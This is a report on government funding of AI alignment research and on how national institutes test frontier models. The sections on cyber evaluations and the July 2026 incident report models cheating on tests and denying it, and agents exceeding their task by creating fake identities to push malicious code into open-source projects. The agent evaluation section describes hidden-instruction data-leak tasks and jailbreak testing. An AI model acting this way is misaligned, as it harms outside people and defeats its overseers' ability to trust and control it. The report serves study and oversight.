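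Canada runs part of its programme through Britain's Alignment Project. Its AI Safety Institute (CAISI, unrelated to the American centre with the same abbreviation) has a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Through that programme, CIFAR is funding four Canadian researchers within the Alignment Project. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are fellows of the Alberta institute Amii, according to Amii (2026). Joining the British project saves Canada the cost of running a separate competition, but it makes the eligibility of Canadian alignment projects depend on British priorities.

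Germany's research ministry pays for SERI, a project on systemic and existential risks from AI. SERI commissioned *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a report on dangers that arise when AI systems interact. Its stated aim is to identify options for politicians as well as researchers, so its output is more useful to a negotiator than a new training method would be. Australia helps fund the Alignment Project and has also paid for its own research, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers so that a weaker judge can find the truth.

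The White House called for similar research funding in July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project opened. The biggest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in the previous year, according to Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds. The Alignment Project's first £15 million (about $20 million) was therefore a large sum for this small field.

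### Should developers help to fund research on their own products?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is about a fifth of the fund. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered computing credits worth up to £5 million when DSIT launched the scheme. Anthropic backed it from the start and Microsoft joined in February 2026, but the government's announcements don't include an amount for either company.

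Gifts of computing and model access are now worth much more than the cash grants. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab help worth up to £200 million. On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. At the exchange rate CNA used that month, this is about £37 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total.

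Nvidia will supply the computing through British cloud companies. The recipients include Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. How much of the computing supports safety research depends on how the recipients use it. The Oxford-led project, BOLD, develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people, which could make them more capable as well as safer. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it also profits when anyone builds larger AI systems.

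When the Alignment Project launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* said that heavy reliance on corporate partners "raises further questions about independence". A company could favour research that improves its products over research that might embarrass it or lead to regulation. Researchers who hope for another grant might also avoid criticising a donor, even if nobody asks them to.

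OpenAI replied that its money did not influence the selection process and only paid for more of the proposals that had already been through expert review. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and AISI planned to decide by mid-November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI also argued that outside researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's dominant methods stop working.

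This reply doesn't cover Anthropic and Amazon, which were involved before the call opened. Under the AISI guidance, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. The guidance doesn't give companies a veto, but it doesn't explain how a company's low score affects a project. AISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing which funders scored which projects and whether any project lost funding as a result.

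The advisers, who AISI says "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, also have ties to developers and grant winners. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but its announcement of LawZero's grant doesn't mention that Bengio advises the fund. These ties don't make the award a bad one. Few people understand alignment well enough to advise on it, and a board without such ties would probably leave out some of the best of them.

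The evidence so far doesn't suggest that companies are suppressing bad news. Baines and colleagues used the fund's money to cast doubt on a method that frontier companies use in some form. The more plausible danger is that company money narrows the range of questions that researchers study. Both of the Alignment Project's questions assume that someone will build very capable systems, and are about how to make them safe. Neither is about when a developer should stop. AISI might well have chosen the same questions without company money, but the fund's dependence on developers gives AISI an obvious reason not to add one about stopping.

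Another complaint is that the companies give too little. The technology news site DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error compared with the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the British government took the project. This criticism is too harsh for theoretical work, since £450,000 can support a small team of mathematicians or economists for a year or two. It is fairer for experiments on the largest models, which the companies can afford but universities can't.

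### Has any result reached a law, a standard or a summit text?

Research funded by these grants almost certainly did not inform the AI summits held so far. The first Alignment Project grants came too late for New Delhi, and the midtraining study came out only in September 2026. The leaders meeting in Miami in December 2026 are the first who could use the study, though Geneva in June 2027 is a more realistic target.

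The systemic grants are older, and some of them can lead to rules more directly. One went to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, for work on AI in hazardous industries. If the centre finds that a chemical plant should not let an AI system control a certain process, the regulator can act on that finding without waiting for an international agreement. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received another grant to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents. A regulator could also adopt these without an international agreement.

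Grant results may also influence policy without anyone citing them. AISI told applicants to the Challenge Fund that their work could feed into its tests of real models and its advice on international governance. If a researcher invents a better way to detect deception and AISI uses it in a test, a minister may act on the test result without hearing of the grant. That makes the value of the grants hard to measure, and AISI has offered little to help. When someone at the 2025 webinar asked how it would ensure that results were practical for regulators, AISI pointed to its criterion on practical use and named no other measures.

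## How do government institutes test frontier models, and what have they found?

A government institute tests a frontier model by giving it a dangerous task in a controlled setting and recording how far it gets. AISI has published enough detail about its cyber tests for an outsider to follow one from start to finish.

### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026, AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a company's computer network by itself. The design and results below come mainly from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

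1. The institute and the developer agree on access, including which safeguards to switch off. Developers usually fit frontier models with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can have these disabled because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. If the filters stayed on, the testers wouldn't learn what the model could do for someone who got past them.
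2. The testers choose a threat. Here it was an attacker who already has access to a small, weakly defended network and orders a model to do the rest.
3. They build tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each exercise tests one skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to combine many skills. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it.
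4. They give the model tools. The model works as an agent, running commands on a computer inside the simulation and using the results to choose its next move. AISI also sets a budget, in this case 100 million tokens per attempt.
5. They repeat the test, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones.
6. They score the attempts. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.
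7. They compare the model with people. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours for the full attack, but it did not report timing anyone.
8. They report privately to the developer, who can then fix problems before release. A private report can include details that would help criminals if the institute published them, such as a working way around a safeguard.
9. They publish a summary. AISI's post on Mythos Preview gave the scores, the limits of the test and some advice on protecting a network.

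The budget in step 4 strongly affects the score. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. A model that fails within the test budget might therefore succeed for a determined criminal or a foreign government willing to spend more.

Scoring is also hard because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Testers who only count retrieved flags will overrate a model that found the answer left exposed. But an unexpected route can still be useful evidence, since a real attacker wouldn't have to follow the route the designers intended. Somebody has to read the record of each run and decide whether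 it counts. No scoring rule can fix the separate problem of a model that recognises a test and behaves differently.

### AISI's cyber results in 2026

AISI has had to replace its cyber tests repeatedly since 2023. It first questioned models in a chat, then gave them capture-the-flag exercises, and later built simulated networks (cyber ranges). No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag exercise before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, AISI reported.

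OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the next model to do well. AISI's set of short exercises contains 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering subjects such as cryptography and attacks on websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview means little, since the two figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by 4.4 points, perhaps because AISI changed the tasks or the settings in between.

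GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in six of ten. The newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed on it, but AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

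Both ranges were easier to attack because nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. The Decoder reported that by May AISI was building harder ranges with active defences.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A model therefore had to discover a weakness that the designers had missed.

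The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and software that watches each computer for attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started without a password and, to succeed, had to gain control of the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

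AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

| Published | Model | Test | Full solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
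| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Digital Watch |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | ARY News |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | ARY News |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | AISI |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Help Net Security |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Help Net Security |

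GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The break-in time of about five hours reported in many headlines was from its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The price matters more than the speed, because even $429 is trivial for a criminal gang that expects a ransom.

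According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. But a model solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI also saw models form hypotheses about how a system worked, test them by experiment, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

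### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

A mistake in the range's router settings gave the models an unplanned advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore good evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in.

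Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to intrusions. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the models had no human help, and a bigger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results.

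The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on. It also had no users to trick and no forgotten old machines, which attackers often target. It is hard to say whether these differences make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes the models' skill under the test conditions, since they might do more with better support. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because an alert security team might stop an attack that worked 12 times out of 12 in an undefended simulation.

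Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, which are often worse than Zero Energy's. He advised organisations to install security updates within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. The NCSC, the national authority on cyber attacks, gave companies this advice on the same day as AISI's finding, without needing a summit or treaty.

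Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. That would matter because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers, and users can remove its safeguards. His forecast relies on AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by several months. In an earlier study, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

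The forecast is reasonable but less certain than it sounds. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra's improvement on Zero Energy, from no successes to success on every attempt, looks like another jump. Open-weight developers may need longer to copy it, or may copy it easily now that they know it is possible.

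Two models now have perfect scores on Zero Energy, so it can distinguish them, or any better model, only by time and cost. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. In April it had also promised ranges with real-time responses to an attack, which Zero Energy lacked. Such a range would show whether a competent defender can stop the model in time, which is the question companies care about most.

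### Why other risks are harder to test

Computer networks suit this kind of testing because AISI can reset a simulated network after every run, and it is usually clear whether the attacker has taken control. But testers can't ask a model to help make a chemical or biological weapon and then see whether it works, so they use substitutes, such as expert questions or harmless laboratory tasks. A model can be excellent at answering questions about viruses without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how closely the substitute resembles the dangerous work, which testers can't check directly.

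Tests of persuasion need many participants. AISI ran large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the study in *Science*. In such an experiment, researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model, and compare them with people who had no such conversation. It is much harder to find out whether a changed opinion lasts for months or changes a vote. Study participants also pay more attention to a chatbot than someone scrolling on a phone does.

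Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't stop or correct it. Researchers can test for early signs by giving an agent a legitimate goal and an opportunity to pursue it by forbidden means. In July 2026 AISI found such behaviour by accident.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all, with the models' cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but they were supposed to attack only the simulated networks.

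In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations instead. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages come from one flawed test and are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent.

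In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. Agents also left messages and accounts online that later agents in the same test found and used. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

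On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The testers stopped every run within an hour. The security team found the problem through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

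The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The missing internet rules are a better excuse, but still a weak one, because a human security tester given the same instructions would not think they permitted deceiving a stranger. AISI had relied on the models' training to supply that kind of judgement. It says its evidence is mixed on whether the agents had worked out that the people were real.

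AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It informed GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project, and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 1 October it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after making three changes:

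- It controls internet access more tightly, and testers have to justify granting any.
- It monitors evaluations while they run, so that it can flag or block an action outside the test.
- It designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

AISI ran Zero Energy in November without internet access, which made the test safer but slightly less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Institutes that want to know the worst a model can do will keep having to choose between safety and realism. In July, AISI accepted too much risk because it had judged internet access safe for weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It deserves credit for admitting this publicly, but people who knew nothing about the test had to deal with the results.

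### A simulated version of the same behaviour

AISI later observed similar behaviour in a simulation, which it reported in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra could reach imitation open-source projects that were outside its task, and it created fake identities and put malicious code into them. It carried out such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

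AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers and was testing a pre-release version. The percentage is how often this happened in one artificial situation with an obvious temptation, which few customers will ever recreate. It is still worrying for anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised, because nobody had told Astra to attack those projects.

OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 about Sol. One of the warnings about Astra was for changing a script to get around a safeguard.

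Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better in everyday office work and worse when solving a hard hacking problem. Astra is also a much better hacker than Sol, as Zero Energy later confirmed, so it may complete attacks that Sol would try and fail. A count of successful attacks reflects both a model's tendency to attack and its skill at attacking. To separate the two, AISI would need to count failed attempts as well.

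The disagreement is a good argument for outside testing. If OpenAI's tests had been the only ones, a customer might have concluded that Astra was the safer model in every respect. OpenAI itself warned against that kind of conclusion on 9 September, when it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public safety document for the model. It wrote that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

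### Can an institute criticise a company whose permission it needs?

AISI has no legal power over developers and relies on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. Its staff may therefore soften their criticism even if nobody tells them to and no developer threatens to stop cooperating.

An institute may have little time with a model before its launch. With GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI had four days of testing, which ended on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI published its findings on 1 December, so the public learned about Zero Energy roughly two weeks after the launch. If AISI had wanted a delay, it could only have asked for one in private.

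AISI had less reason to ask in this case. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI said its results supported that rating, Constantin reports. The public version also had safeguards that the tested version lacked. It would be harder if a developer rated its model as safe and AISI disagreed. An institute without legal powers could then publish its objection and hope that customers, journalists or ministers took notice.

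Defenders of the voluntary system reply that cooperation gives an institute earlier and deeper access than a hostile relationship would. AISI receives models before release and can have their classifiers switched off, which an ordinary customer can't. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and is investigating the July incident with Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that only let officials test the public version of a model would be much less useful. But a law could also require developers to provide unreleased models and switch off the classifiers, so the need for deeper access is as good a reason for a well-designed law as for a voluntary system.

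AISI's record is better than its critics might expect. In about ten weeks in 2026, it reported that five leading models cheated, attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5, and published the 29.2% figure for Astra. OpenAI still gave it pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the Astra result.

Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI in September, only weeks after the institute published its incident report. This may have been the punishment critics warn about, but AISI had also paused its own riskiest cyber tests at the time, so the timing doesn't establish a motive. The episode does show that AISI can lack access to a frontier model for reasons the public can't check.

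Outsiders also can't easily tell whether tests lead to safer models. AISI's incident report details the changes to its own procedures but contains much less about the models, beyond a promise to keep working with the two companies. If Anthropic has since trained Mythos 5 not to deceive strangers, that would be among the most useful results of the incident, and AISI should publish it. A short public record of each test would help, giving the dates, the safeguards switched off, the main problems reported to the developer and what the developer did about each. AISI could leave out anything that would help an attacker.

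A second institute could also provide a check on both AISI and the developers. CAISSI is the obvious candidate because most of the leading companies are American. But the White House stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders might never hear if it tested GPT-6.2 Astra and got a different result from AISI's.

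## Can institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model?

Institutes can get the same result, but usually not at the first attempt. In late 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school maths problems, and the model's scores differed by more than five percentage points until the institutes compared their code. Gaps like this matter in negotiations because a government that dislikes one institute's finding can cite another's lower score.

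All three institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which tries to find and remove such differences.

### How the Network began and why it changed its name

Governments declared their intention to cooperate on AI safety science at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Six months later, in San Francisco, their institutes launched what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), with a mission statement. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

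The United States was the Network's first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the Network started with three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on the first.

The Network took its present name in December 2025, when members met in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of evaluation, so that people can trust AI and adopt it with confidence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the purpose differently, saying that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and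 counter authoritarian influence". Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026.

The Network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, although governments created it to cooperate on AI safety. People who saw the British and American name changes of 2025 as a retreat can make the same complaint here. "Measurement" does describe much of the Network's work better than "safety" did, since its first joint project was a school maths test. But measuring what a model can do is different from testing whether it is dangerous. In 2025 members tested whether models would help with crimes, whereas their first guidance, from July 2026, leaves out tests of safeguards. This is weak evidence of a retreat, because it is only one document and members plan to write more.

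### One maths test, three scores

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, held in October and November 2024. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used well-known public tests, including two that the best models had probably already mastered, because they wanted to study the testing rather than the model.

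On the maths test, GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% when Singapore's institute tested it, 94.8% in Britain's test and 96.4% in America's. The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to the way a program picked the final answer out of the text. A model that can solve a problem is still marked wrong if it reaches the limit halfway through a calculation or if the program picks up the wrong number.

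After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, more than the two institutes' stated margins of error combined, so their methods probably still differed in some way.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions and no examples, and 77.5 with four examples from the Singaporean team. The American team asked the model to reason and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test, and it scored 82.7.

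The American figure is closer to what a skilled user could get out of the model, and the British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, so none of these scores is the one correct score. A minister who wants to know the worst a criminal could do with a model needs a figure like the American one, while a hospital that wants to know how its staff will fare may need one like the British. Either figure can mislead if the institute publishes it without the method.

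Only the American team ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its examples of reasoning in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

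Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to see whether a model that handles harmful requests safely in English also does so in nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules. A third model graded the answers, and then people graded them too.

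*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and jailbreaks produced much larger gaps. In a separate run, Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

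Some differences came from the translations. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. In another prompt, a translator changed "Hello" to the Malay spelling "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it wasn't an English word. Anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken either case for a difference in the model's safety.

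The results also depended on who graded the answers. Of 400 Japanese answers from one model, the automated grader found 41 unacceptable (about 10%) and the human graders found 81 (about 20%). The automated grader never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so all its mistakes here were in the model's favour. Across the exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

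The real gap between the human and automated graders may be wider, because the Japanese team could see the automated verdicts while they worked. Human grading is also an imperfect standard. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed significantly about several answers, and reviewers occasionally changed their minds on a second reading.

### AI agents

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the Network's largest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (July 2025) stresses that the exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The published participant lists for this exercise and the previous one include every member except the United States, although the testers used American code for one of the cyber tests.

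Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless in themselves, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger model and 23% for a smaller one. These rates are far below the scores in the language exercise, but the models and tasks were different.

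Agents could fail by committing fraud or leaking data, but also by refusing a harmless task or using their tools wrongly, so the low pass rates don't measure only unsafe behavior. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translation made this worse, because if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

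A model could also appear safer because it was less capable. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the tests of information leaks, apparently because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In one case, graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. This is a serious weakness because institutes can't have people read every step that thousands of agents take.

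AISI led a separate set of cyber tests, which it ran with the EU's AI Office and Australia. The tests used two open-weight models, labelled E and F, and two collections of capture-the-flag exercises, InterCode and the harder Cybench. The institutes started from common settings and then varied them one at a time.

| Setting | What the institutes did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's InterCode score fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
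| Attempts | Ran each task ten times | On InterCode, Model E solved 49% of tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F 57% |
| Token limit | Doubled it from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Tools | Removed direct access to Python or to the command line | Slightly lower scores; the agents usually found a way round |
| Prompt | Added instructions on how to reason | Model E's InterCode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, but the effect was not significant in the overall analysis |

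The number of attempts matters especially when two institutes compare results. If each had run every InterCode task once, they could have got different results on half of the tasks by chance, though many of those differences would have cancelled out in the total. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five.

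The finding on token limits does not hold for at least one newer model. Models E and F gained little beyond 1 million tokens, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million when AISI tested it in April 2026. Two institutes that gave Mythos Preview different budgets could therefore report quite different levels of danger. Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget.

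Faults in the tests lowered the scores as well. One prompt told the agent to use a file with the wrong name, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but two institutes with different computer systems might encounter different faults and blame the model.

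Only the first exercise compared several institutes' scores on the same tests. In the later ones, Singapore ran most of the language and fraud tests, and the institutes divided the cyber settings among themselves. The results therefore help explain why institutes might disagree, but not how often they would disagree today. None of the exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, where a wrong result could do the most harm.

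### What the Network tells evaluators to do

In San Diego, members agreed on eight principles. Evaluators should set an objective before they start, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, and fit the test settings to the objective. They should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state how uncertain the results are, and account for different languages and cultures. Members left five questions open, including how much to publish about dangerous capabilities and how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it.

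The Network turned some of this into practical advice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests that somebody else has already written. In outline, an evaluator should:

1. Decide what the test is for and define the ability it should measure.
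2. Choose a test of suitable difficulty, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training.
3. Divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.
4. Begin with small runs to catch mistakes, then ask each question several times and report the uncertainty.
5. Compare a sample of the automated grader's verdicts with human ones.
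6. Keep full records of the model's answers, the model version and every setting.
7. Read the records for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

Step 3 prevents evaluators from adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, a common error that can inflate the result. Step 5 would reveal a grader as lenient as the one in the Japanese test. The three institutes used records like those in step 6 to explain Singapore's low maths score.

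The advice is sound, but it leaves out most of the tests ministers worry about. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. AISI's simulated computer networks test agents, and its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without being asked concerns the model's tendencies. Two institutes could follow the guidance and still get different results on either kind of test.

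The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so governments can't use it to decide what score should worry them. It also leaves open which steps a small organisation can skip and whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough. France's institute has since suggested starting with light tests and testing more deeply only if those find something, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

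The guidance is not binding. It lists what evaluators "should" do, without inspections or penalties, and developers don't have to accept a result just because the evaluator followed it. But regulators and customers could give it force by asking evaluators to follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and following the Network's advice would make that easier for testers to demonstrate.

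### What agreements between two countries add

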